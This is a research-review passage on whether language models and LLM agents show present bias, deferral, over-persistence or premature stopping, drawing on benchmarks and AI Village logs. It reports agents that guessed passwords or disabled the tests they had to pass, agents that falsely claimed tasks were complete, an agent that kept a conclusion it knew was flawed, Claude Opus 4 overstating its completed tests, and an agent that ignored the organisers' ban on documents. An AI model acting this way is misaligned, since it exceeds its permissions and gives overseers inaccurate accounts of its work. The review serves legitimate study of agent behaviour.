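Mazeika and colleagues did not observe a reversal of this kind, because every question offered $1,000 now as one of the options. Their data also fit a second model that never reverses because its weights are fixed by date, so that a payment due t months after the day of the questionnaire always has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + 0.1t). On that day, the two models give identical answers. At month 24, however, the second model still values a dollar paid at month 30 at 85 percent of a dollar paid immediately, so it values the $1,500 at $1,275 and waits as planned. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, its schedule is time-consistent.

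Asking about two future dates would help but not settle the matter. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes the psychologist George Ainslie's report that most adults would rather have $50 immediately than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting and the paper's own model, in which discounting varies randomly over time, can both explain these answers. But an agent that fixes its weights by date can also give both answers on the same day. To detect a reversal, an experimenter would have to ask again after four years, or at least tell a language model that four years had passed.

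### Patience and present bias

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with a larger set of 240 questions. Each model had to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the two options in reverse order half the time. Fish and colleagues then found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A higher rate means less patience.

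The rate fell from 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.8 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The newer model's choices were also more consistent, scoring 0.91 for reliability compared with 0.80, on a scale where 1 means every choice fits a single interest rate. Newer models weren't always more patient, though. The rate rose from 5.4 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 percent for the later Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

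None of these overall rates measures present bias, because an agent with any constant rate keeps to its plans. Present bias would show up as a difference between delays, with a high annual rate over one month and a lower one over longer periods:

| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
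| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Both Claude models had their highest discount rate at five years, so the change between them looks like a gain in patience rather than a loss of present bias. Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month, out of the four delays. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate should keep falling as the delay grows, but only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell at every step.

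GPT-4o's rates, which drop after one month and then level off, look more like quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If its long-run rate is 6 percent, its one-month answers imply a β of about 0.994. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a long-run rate of 9 percent, gives about 0.987. These biases are tiny compared with the one in the Akerlof package example, where β is 2/3. With a β of 0.987 and an effort of 10, a naive planner would put off shipping the package only if the loss from a day's delay were less than about 0.13. Under a pure eventual goal, however, even this bias would be enough to make the planner put off the task.

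Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates might instead reflect switching costs. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month because tracking a future payment would cost most users more than the extra $5. A fixed cost like this can produce the same pattern without any present bias. Suppose a user discounts at 5 percent a year and also values the trouble of tracking any later payment at $1.50. The implied annual rate is then 23 percent over one month, 8 percent over six months, 6 percent over one year and 5 percent over five years. This user need not reverse a plan, because someone already tracking a payment may face no further trouble by waiting another month.

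### Answers that change with the question

A time preference that changes with the wording of a question is a poor basis for predicting whether a model will defer. Fish and colleagues tested for such changes by giving the user one of 36 names. The name had no significant effect on the interest rates of the six models they tested, and differences between models explained 98 percent of the variation.

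Larger changes to the task gave less stable results. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models lists of choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. A model had to reply only with the number of the first question at which it would switch to the later payment. The instructions varied, for example telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, to act as a finance minister, or to imagine living through a disaster. Each model handled 464 to 676 requests.

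Mazyaki and colleagues converted the switching points into discount factors, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. A model that fully followed the two instructions about time would therefore shift its discount factor by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both of which reason at length before answering, came close to that shift. GPT-4o sometimes discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Its answers also varied when the same question was repeated, while Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time.

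The scattered answers are hard to reconcile with the smooth curve that Mazeika and colleagues found for the same model family. The format may be part of the reason. A model that has to scan a list and reply with only a number can misread the list, and the error then looks like a change in patience. Waiting also gains the model only a cent or so, although refusing to wait four weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 means turning down an annual interest rate of about 95 percent.

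But paired choices don't guarantee orderly answers either. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum sooner or a larger sum later, with the larger sum at roughly $25, $55 or $85. Under normal discounting, the chance of choosing the later sum rises with the premium and falls with the delay. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

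### Time preference inside a model

If a model computes a time preference internally, researchers may be able to find it without relying on a single questionnaire. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for one in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that computes in a series of layers. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and the best was right 99.2 percent of the time. They also copied activity from one run of the model into another to see which parts changed its choice. These methods pointed to the later layers, 17 to 35.

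These layers first represent the time horizon in a prompt as a graded quantity, from seconds to centuries. As the model moves from the user's message to its own reply, the activity separates into two clear groups, one for each choice. Adding a pattern of activity at layer 22 raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, and adding the opposite pattern pushed answers towards the short term. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies a similar technique to users' questions about whether to take one sum of money now or another later.

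These interventions are evidence that something inside the model affects how it trades the present against the future, but not that the model has present bias, because an intervention that makes every answer more long-term could leave a planner either consistent or inconsistent over time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured discounting with the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices for people. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of human participants. A low score indicates patience, but it can't confirm that the discount curve is hyperbolic, because the scoring assumes that it is. The researchers treat the shape of the curve as an open question for language models. Step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in the 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

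The study's strangest result came from a test in which models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, given a stated horizon for judging the outcome. If the horizon was between one and five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on which option was listed first. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A model can therefore have a measurable internal time preference and still fail to apply it to a deadline stated in its prompt.

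### Whose cost, and what is a cost now?

In present-bias models, the agent bears the consequences of its own choices. Akerlof, for example, had to pack the box himself. The language models in *EconEvals* instead chose for a user, who would receive the money and do the waiting. A model that turns down $103 in a year might do so because it believes the user could earn 5 percent elsewhere, not because it prefers earlier rewards. Fish and colleagues found that when a prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted, the 15 models they tested followed it in at least 94 percent of cases, so one sentence was enough to replace the rate a model would otherwise have used.

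Even when a question addresses the model as "you", the model receives no money. Money is also an awkward measure of present bias in people, since someone who receives $100 today can spend it later. Effort is a better measure because a person has to make the effort at a particular time.

It is unclear what would count as effort for a language model. A long calculation uses more computing time, but the user or the company running the model pays for it. Developers can penalise long answers during training, as Ayoub and colleagues did, and the model may then learn to keep its answers short. This could resemble avoiding effort, but it would not by itself give present effort more weight than the same effort later. An experimenter could also build a drawback into a task, for example by limiting the number of actions the model can take or deducting points from its score. The drawback would occur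 at a definite time, though the model may take it into account only because the instructions tell it to.

### From stated preferences to repeated decisions

Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as measuring stated preferences. They also ran a limited test of whether models act on those preferences, using open-ended questions such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. However, each question required only a single answer, and the models had nothing to carry out afterwards.

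Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, came closer to measuring conduct over time. They based their experiment on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could have one treat at once or a larger reward if they waited. At each simulated minute, a model could eat the marshmallow for a reward of 1 or keep waiting, and it received 2 if it lasted about 20 minutes. All 19,200 runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They varied the character the model had to play, whether it could see what others did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

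The model ate the marshmallow at its first decision in 12.5 percent of runs and waited to the end in 75.9 percent. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating at any given minute by about 66, and characters who craved sweets also ate more often. Seeing others' choices and having to ask itself questions both made eating more likely. When the model was assigned no age or appetite, it waited to the end in almost every run. Much of the impatience therefore came from the roles. The model also had little reason to find waiting unpleasant, since each minute of waiting was only a line of text announcing it.

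In the remaining 11.6 percent of runs, the model waited at least once and then ate. Present bias doesn't predict this, although it looks like a broken resolution. Geometric, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents should all eat at once or not at all, because the larger reward keeps getting closer while the smaller one stays at 1. For example, waiting for the reward of 2 is worth about 1.09 with 20 minutes left and 1.47 with 10 minutes left to an agent that discounts geometrically at 0.97 a minute, so if it waits at the start, it has even more reason to wait later.

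Something else must explain the late eaters. It may be random variation, since a constant chance of eating of about 0.75 percent per minute would produce roughly the same total. They may also have followed the example of others who had already eaten, which would count as new information. The experiment also tests the opposite of deferral, because giving in means taking a reward too early, whereas the button agent puts off an effort until too late. A present-biased agent can do both, but evidence that agents take rewards too early doesn't show that they also put off effort.

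*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) directly compared models' stated preferences with their repeated decisions, though it did not test preferences about time. Three models answered 15 sets of questions about sharing money and protecting the environment. They then played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, in 500 scenarios per game. When the models were not told what to value, their answers implied that they gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in their answers.

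If stated generosity predicts conduct this badly, stated patience may do no better, but these games can't show that. Abels and colleagues used each model's moves to estimate its discount factor and how often it seemed to look only one step ahead, but they had no questionnaire on time preference to compare these estimates with. Their method also assumes geometric discounting, so it can't detect present bias, although an agent that plans ahead in one round and looks only one step ahead in the next could still drop its own plan. They mention a study by Cook and colleagues (2026) that estimates discounting from a series of decisions in a simulated job search, which, like these games, is closer to conduct than a choice between two sums.

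None of these experiments shows a model abandoning its own earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. To show that, an experimenter would have to give a model an unpleasant or burdensome step, ask when it will take it, move the scenario forward to that date, and offer another postponement without any new information. Lamont and colleagues ran the equivalent check on their simulated planner by comparing each action with the plan from one step earlier. With a language model, the experimenter would also have to decide whether to leave the earlier plan in view. A model that can see the plan might follow it merely to stay consistent with the text, while one that can't might postpone the step with no record of having planned to take it.

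## Task experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal. We can learn more about deferral from an agent's log, which records what it did at every step, than from answers to a questionnaire. Researchers have found plenty of delay in such logs, but little of it clearly meets all four conditions for deferral. Many agents fail in the opposite way, by stopping too soon.

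### Planning without acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, gave the first detailed account of agents that plan instead of acting. They had 19 models try to fix real software faults and described three patterns in the logs. In "analysis paralysis", an agent writes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them. In "premature disengagement", it ends the task because of an unchecked prediction about what would happen. In "rogue actions", it issues several dependent actions without waiting for the result of the first.

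Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 3,908 logs from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that the agent had ignored its environment completely. The scoring model had no information about whether the fix had worked. Four experts also scored 20 logs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

Models with higher scores fixed fewer faults. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason at length, and about 16 points lower among other models. But smaller models tended to have higher scores, so weaker models may be bad at both planning and programming. Comparing runs of the same model gives better evidence. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0 percent of the faults in a single run, and 27.3 percent when Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower score.

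However, the score is a poor measure of deferral. An agent can score 10 by quitting without checking or by taking a series of untested actions. An agent that keeps retrying similar fixes can score 0, as long as it waits for each result.

Analysis paralysis by itself comes close to meeting the test. The agent has the tools to act and has planned what to do, but it keeps planning without learning anything from its environment. The delay may have come partly from the required tool-call format, however. When o1 at high effort used its built-in format instead, its average score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent. An agent that waits because delay carries no penalty would have no reason to act sooner in a different format. The models tested are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025.

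Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4. Their benchmark, PushBench, includes backlogs of small jobs, such as correcting a file's description. A job counts only once the agent has submitted it and an automatic checker has accepted it. GPT-5.4 was tested in two basic harnesses, the programs that run the model and pass it the results of its actions, and had no jobs accepted in any of the 24 backlogs. When the harness prevented it from stopping early, it used up all its steps in every run and still had nothing accepted.

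GPT-5.4 completed 11 of the same 24 backlogs in a harness with a memory system, so it was able to do the work. Cai and colleagues describe loops in which agents kept inspecting files without submitting anything. These loops look like endless preparation, but it is unclear whether the model still planned to submit the jobs or had lost track of what to do next.

### Losing count

PushBench also asks agents to find a set number of files or other items in a software project. Cai and colleagues gave these tasks to two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent succeeded in 7 of 9 runs when it had to find 50 items and in 3 of 9 when it had to find 100. Telling the agents to keep a checklist did not change these results. With only nine runs per agent at each target, the drop could be due to chance, but the earlier models also did worse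 as the target rose.

Agents can miss the target by stopping too soon or by running out of steps. In one basic harness, the balance between the two differed between models:

| Model | Released | Reached the target | Stopped too soon | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 31% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 17% | 58% | 25% |

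Much of the wasted effort was repetition. In the other basic harness, 88 percent of the items that GPT-4.1 mini submitted were duplicates. An agent that submits the same file twenty times isn't deferring, because it takes the required step but doesn't keep track of having done so.

Cai and colleagues then added a controller that kept the records for the agent. It removed duplicates, moved repeated searches on to new pages and blocked early stops. In the harness shown in the table, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 17 to 78 percent. Blocking early stops alone raised it to only 22 percent.

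A further test with GPT-4.1 separated the effects of the controller's parts. Removing duplicates and tracking search pages brought the success rate to 44 percent. Adding a buffer that helped the agent submit items it had already seen brought it to 72 percent. Agents had therefore often come across useful items without submitting them. They may have put off submitting these items, but they may also have forgotten them or not recognised that they qualified.

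### Searching until the deadline

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of agents waiting until the last moment. The agents had to answer questions that required two facts, using a search tool and at most eight actions. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with an unrelated paragraph. In others, the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up early wasn't always right.

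After each result, Zhang and colleagues asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful. The original agent never saw this question, so it couldn't affect the run. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 percent of questions.

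Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114. It could often have answered from memory.

The standard instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions or that a missing answer counted as wrong. The agents therefore had no stated deadline or penalty for searching, which is close to having a pure eventual goal. Zhang and colleagues then told the agents about both rules and displayed a count of the actions.

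The three smallest models now answered more often, but when the tool was failing, 51 to 79 percent of their answers came on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models' typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They searched about twice as many times but were right no more often. An agent that loses nothing by waiting would also act only when the deadline forces it to.

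The researchers told the agents that a correct answer was worth 1 and that each search would deduct 0.05. After five useless results, the small models would have been right about 16 percent of the time, so answering was worth about 0.16. Two more useless searches would deduct 0.10, which gave the models a reason to answer sooner, but they still answered at the deadline. Indifference between answering now and later therefore can't fully explain their behaviour, unless they ignored the penalty. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

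The small models are Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) and Qwen3-8B (April 2025). When the larger Qwen3-32B, also from April 2025, answered depended less on the deadline. When told the limit, it answered around the sixth action, and doubling the limit delayed its answer by about one step. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, stopped partly in response to the evidence. But it too used up its actions on 45 percent of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

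These agents meet three of the four conditions for deferral. They could answer, they repeatedly chose not to, and by their own judgment the latest searches had taught them nothing. It is unclear whether they meet the fourth, which is intending to answer. The task required an answer, but nobody asked the agents when they planned to give one, and an agent that only repeats its previous kind of action would produce the same log.

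Zhang and colleagues found a remedy that doesn't depend on the deadline. After five useless results in a row, the harness removed every option except answering. Average success across all the tool conditions rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four main open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the limit no longer delayed the answer. When the researchers put the rule only in the instructions, the agents followed it partly or not at all.

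### Persisting when the task is impossible

An agent can also keep working long after it has evidence that it can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable programming tasks and added obstacles, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each obstacle, they defined in advance what the agent had to see and try before it had enough evidence that only outside help would work. This let them distinguish agents that gave up before this point (premature handoff) from those that carried on after it (over-persistence).

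The benchmark, ImpasseBench, covers eight models. The oldest are two sizes of Qwen3-Coder (July 2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rest are from 2026 and include Kimi K2.5 (January), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (midyear).

When an obstacle required outside help, agents had enough evidence to recognize this after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34 percent of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. All agents could have stopped at any time by submitting their work marked as unverified.

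Chen and colleagues next gave the agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it:

| Obstacles that need outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps until the evidence was sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |

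The agents were still trying to do the original job. They weren't deferring the repair, because they couldn't make it. They could have reported the problem, but nothing indicates that they planned to do so later.

Premature handoff was much rarer. Without the tool, agents stopped before they had enough evidence in 1.3 percent of these runs. But the tool caused some early handoffs when the fault was temporary. In ten runs, nine of them by one version of GPT-5.6, the agent asked for help without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. If designers make it easier to stop, then, agents will sometimes give up on tasks they could finish.

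### Stopping with time left

In longer runs, agents often stop when they could still improve their work. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The seven models, all from 2026, included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could submit work repeatedly, and only their best score counted.

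The agent ended 66 percent of the runs, typically after using about a third of the time allowed. It usually stopped just after submitting work, whether or not that submission had improved its score. In 87 percent of these runs, the agent claimed in its last message that the task was complete. Only 3 percent of these messages mentioned time, and the agent checked the clock in only a tenth of all runs.

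To find out whether more work would have helped, Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score when it stopped but continued working. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100. On FrontierSWE, a separate set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, the gain was 7.2 points.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after a fifth of the available time, while GLM-5.2 typically used all of it. After a long stretch without improvement, the next improvement was less likely to come soon but was no smaller, so such a stretch was a poor reason to stop a run. An observer who saw only the flat score might mistake an agent still making useful attempts for one that was deferring.

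Research agents also finish without fixing problems they have found. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 800 runs in which agents started with a scientific question, developed an idea, ran experiments, wrote a report and reviewed their own work. The eight models were all from 2026 except GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. In 82.5 percent of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and then left its conclusion unchanged.

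In one run, an agent reported that a simple method for predicting a building's energy use beat a neural network by 22.4 percent. In its own review, the agent noted that the network had hardly learned anything, which made the comparison "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple comparison, but it did neither and kept the claim in the abstract. This was a premature stop because the agent finished the task with no sign that it still planned to correct the error.

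Another of Fei and colleagues' cases looks more like procrastination. An agent was scored on its average over six problems. It wrote that one problem, with a score of −12.1, was holding down the total. After one failed attempt to improve that score, the agent went back to a problem it was already doing well on and raised its score there from 0.38 to 0.79. This added only 0.07 to the average, whereas halving the deficit on the bad problem would have added about 1.

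But the agent had also written that the bad problem was limited by the available data. If it believed that it could do no better, it had dropped the step rather than deferred it, because deferring a step requires still intending to return to it.

Stopping too early in the ordinary sense, over-polishing one part of the work, and sticking with a failed approach together made up about 3 percent of all the failures Fei and colleagues recorded. These counts are approximate because another AI agent did most of the classification, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in its judgments about whether agents reflected on their work. They also can't rule out that limits on time and text contributed to early stopping.

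### Why the agents delay

Poor progress tracking explains much of the repetition in PushBench. GPT-5.4 did far better when the harness kept a record of its submissions, and a general memory system helped about as much. But poor tracking can't explain the search agents' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues showed the three small models a running count of their useless results at every step and asked them to weigh continuing against answering, but the models' decisions still didn't follow the count.

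A model might reasonably search again if it is unsure whether the tool will recover, so Zhang and colleagues asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but the other two small models did not. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, so uncertainty about the tool is a weak explanation for why it kept searching, at least for this model.

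The coding agents may instead have been unsure whether they were allowed to stop. The tool for requesting help barely changed how long they took to gather evidence, but it more than halved the number of calls they made afterwards. The tool and its instructions indicated that an unfinished task was an acceptable result. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from this permission and how much from having a new action available.

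Training could plausibly cause both early stopping and over-persistence. A model rewarded for finishing its turn with a convincing answer may learn to stop as soon as it has something to submit, while one rewarded only for solving the task may learn never to give up. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation for their coding agents, but they did not test it by varying the training. The completion claims in AutoLab fit the first explanation equally well. Neither behaviour is therefore good evidence for a particular training effect unless researchers know what the developers rewarded.

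*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that training can change when a model stops. In medical interviews and mathematics problems, untrained models often stopped too early or too late. For the interviews, the researchers built pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. They labelled a conversation "stop" if the last answer made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and "continue" if it did not. Training on such pairs, with written reasons for each decision, improved both the timing and the results. The study dates from October 2025, so the models it used are more than a year old.

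Ordinary training for search did not have this effect. Search-R1, a 2025 agent whose developers rewarded it for correct answers, kept searching until its budget ran out on 45 percent of the questions when the tool kept failing. On another 27 percent, it answered from memory after one or two searches.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent in a long run may lose track of earlier steps. This might contribute to the failures at 100 items, where a run could last 180 steps, but it probably doesn't explain the behavior of the search agents, which had only eight actions by default. Cuadron and colleagues found no link between window size and their overthinking score, but their example compares two models with windows of the same size, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a larger window.

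None of these experiments tests for present bias. The closest is *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, in which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B find its way through a network of facts. The model often chose a first step that looked good immediately but led away from the answer, and it did better when the program simulated later steps before choosing. This is short-sightedness, but the model was choosing between routes, not between acting now and acting later.

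### Tasks that take people several hours

Language-model agents now complete some long tasks, so they do not generally defer whenever a task is long. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

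The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they could not measure much longer horizons well. METR has also reported that the abilities that models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Claude Opus 4.5's figure of nearly five hours is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent worked. The agent completed tasks of that length in about half of its attempts, which is strong evidence against a general tendency to put off the final step.

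However, these tasks have clear endpoints. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so the agent can often find out whether it has finished. The result is weaker evidence about goals such as "keep improving the website", which are never complete. The time horizon also doesn't distinguish a run that failed because of a programming error from one in which the agent prepared until its time ran out.

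## Records of agents left with open-ended goals

The task experiments all ended within a day, too soon to show how an agent treats an open-ended goal over weeks. The AI Village, a group of language-model agents, provides a longer record. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the group on weekdays since April 2025 and shares the agents' logs. The logs show a lot of preparation and waiting. Several episodes come close to deferral, but none clearly meets all four conditions.

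### How the Village works

Each agent in the AI Village has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and all the agents share a group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each prompt to an agent contains its current goal, its own notes and recent events. After about 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the program that runs the agent prompts it to write down what it needs to remember, and the agent then starts a new session from its notes. An agent may therefore lose a plan it made the day before if it didn't write it down.

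The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. The running time rose to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* later reported 27 agents running for eight hours a day. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The organisers usually set a new goal every one to four weeks and then send one to four steering messages a week. In the first months, the public could also write in the chat, which both helped and distracted the agents.

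### Ten days of benchmark design

On 18 July 2025, Day 108 of the AI Village, the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit and test themselves on it. The agents were OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* recounts that they began by forming sub-committees and writing policy documents. Three of them independently produced nearly identical frameworks with the same name. They then wrote task descriptions, scoring rules and systems of categories, but hardly tested themselves.

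On Day 118, an organiser told the agents that they had spent almost all their time on Google Docs and added, "I'd love to see you actually 'doing stuff'!" According to the summary, the agents had been writing for two weeks, but its day numbers give ten days, or at most 30 hours of running time.

Claude Opus 4 changed course at once. It built small web programs, such as visualisation tools and testing frameworks, in about 25 minutes each. It had reported 30 completed benchmarks by Day 122 and 50 by Day 128, but AI Village later wrote in a review of the year that Opus 4 had done only a fraction of the more than 50 tests it claimed to have completed.

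The other agents made less progress. Gemini tried five video programs, one after another, while trying to make a documentary. On Day 120, o3 began looking through a spreadsheet's version history for one deleted row, and it was still scrolling when the goal ended on Day 133.

Opus 4 comes closest to meeting the test for deferral. It could have started earlier, since it built working programs with the same tools as soon as the organiser asked. It also kept writing documents session after session. It is less clear whether it had learned anything that justified waiting, because the agents had to design a benchmark before they could take it. A day or two of design was part of the task, but a tenth day of writing scoring rules seems to have added little. The evidence for intention is weakest. The agents were writing tests they were supposed to take, and their prompts reminded them of the goal,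 but the summary quotes no agent saying when it would begin.

The organiser's message shows that Opus 4 had been able to act, but not that it would otherwise have written documents forever, because there was no second Village without the message for comparison. The message also clarified the goal, which would have corrected a misunderstanding if Opus 4 had thought the organisers wanted the documents.

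The response also doesn't show what caused the delay. An agent indifferent between starting now and starting later might begin after any small push. A present-biased agent might begin because ignoring the organiser now had an immediate downside. An agent that had trusted its next session to start the tests might also begin, because it was asked to act now.

### Spreadsheets, pauses and a ban on documents

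The agents had shown the same habit while pursuing the Village's first goal, raising money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they wrote so many documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. GPT-4o instead paused itself on successive days for reasons the organisers couldn't determine, and they replaced it on the twelfth day. It could have been deferring or giving up, and without a stated plan the two look the same.

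OpenAI's o3 repeatedly went back to spreadsheets. In August 2025 the organisers asked the agents to complete as many games as they could in a week, and according to AI Digest's timeline, o3 spent the whole week searching its browser history for a spreadsheet. If it still meant to play the games after finding the spreadsheet, it was deferring them, but the timeline includes no such plan. Its notes from the benchmark goal do contain plans, including one to keep dragging the scrollbar in its next session until the right date appears. But o3 was attempting that step every day and failing, so it wasn't deferring it.

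By October the organisers had tried banning documents and spreadsheets. The message reproduced in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) let each agent choose any goal for the week that didn't involve creating them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, some of which the ban may have encouraged. Claude Opus 4.1 looked into online learning platforms for two days and then, despite the ban, wrote a document called "AI Ethics and Governance Framework 2025". On the third day, an organiser had to remind the agents to stop waiting around.

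Sonnet 4.5's behavior is better evidence of intention. Kozobarich reports that during a run of short sessions with technical faults, Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress this time and then quit 80 minutes early. A naive planner, who sincerely expects to do the work next time, would behave the same way. But the faults make it unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 could have done the work, and a model can also promise progress because that is the usual reply to a reminder.

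### Early and late 2025 models

AI Village's review found that models from late 2025 stayed on task longer than those from the spring. It reports that o3 regularly abandoned its goals for spreadsheets and that GPT-5.2 had not, but GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and had had little time to do so. GPT-5, released in August, tended to work on spreadsheets for weeks, as o3 did.

Comparisons between agents working on the same goal at the same time are more reliable. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. When the agents built an online museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and 3.7 Sonnet made 8. The newer model worked faster, but both were already acting, so these figures provide little evidence about deferral. According to the review, even the late-2025 agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

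Preparation continued to displace other work in early 2026. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* describes agents spending most of a day expanding a log of the Village's history from 276 events to 487. One agent noticed that, for the second session in a row, it had set out to find gaps in the Village's projects and stopped after collecting preliminary data.

A second charity fundraiser that spring raised $510, compared with about $2,000 in 2025. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor events, and Kimi K2.6, added in the last days, waiting. But the organisers mainly blame a loss of public interest for the lower total and warn against drawing conclusions about the models from that total.

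### Four months of goals without an end

The best evidence about newer models comes from a set of goals that ran from 6 July to 6 November 2026. AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs* says that 22 agents began with 22 different goals, and others joined later. Many of the goals told the agent to maximise something, so no result could complete them. Most of the agents acted quickly. Claude Fable 5, for example, had a merchandise shop to run and made its first sale within 90 minutes. A few results show how widely the agents differed:

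| Agent | Goal or project | Result by early November |
|---|---|---|
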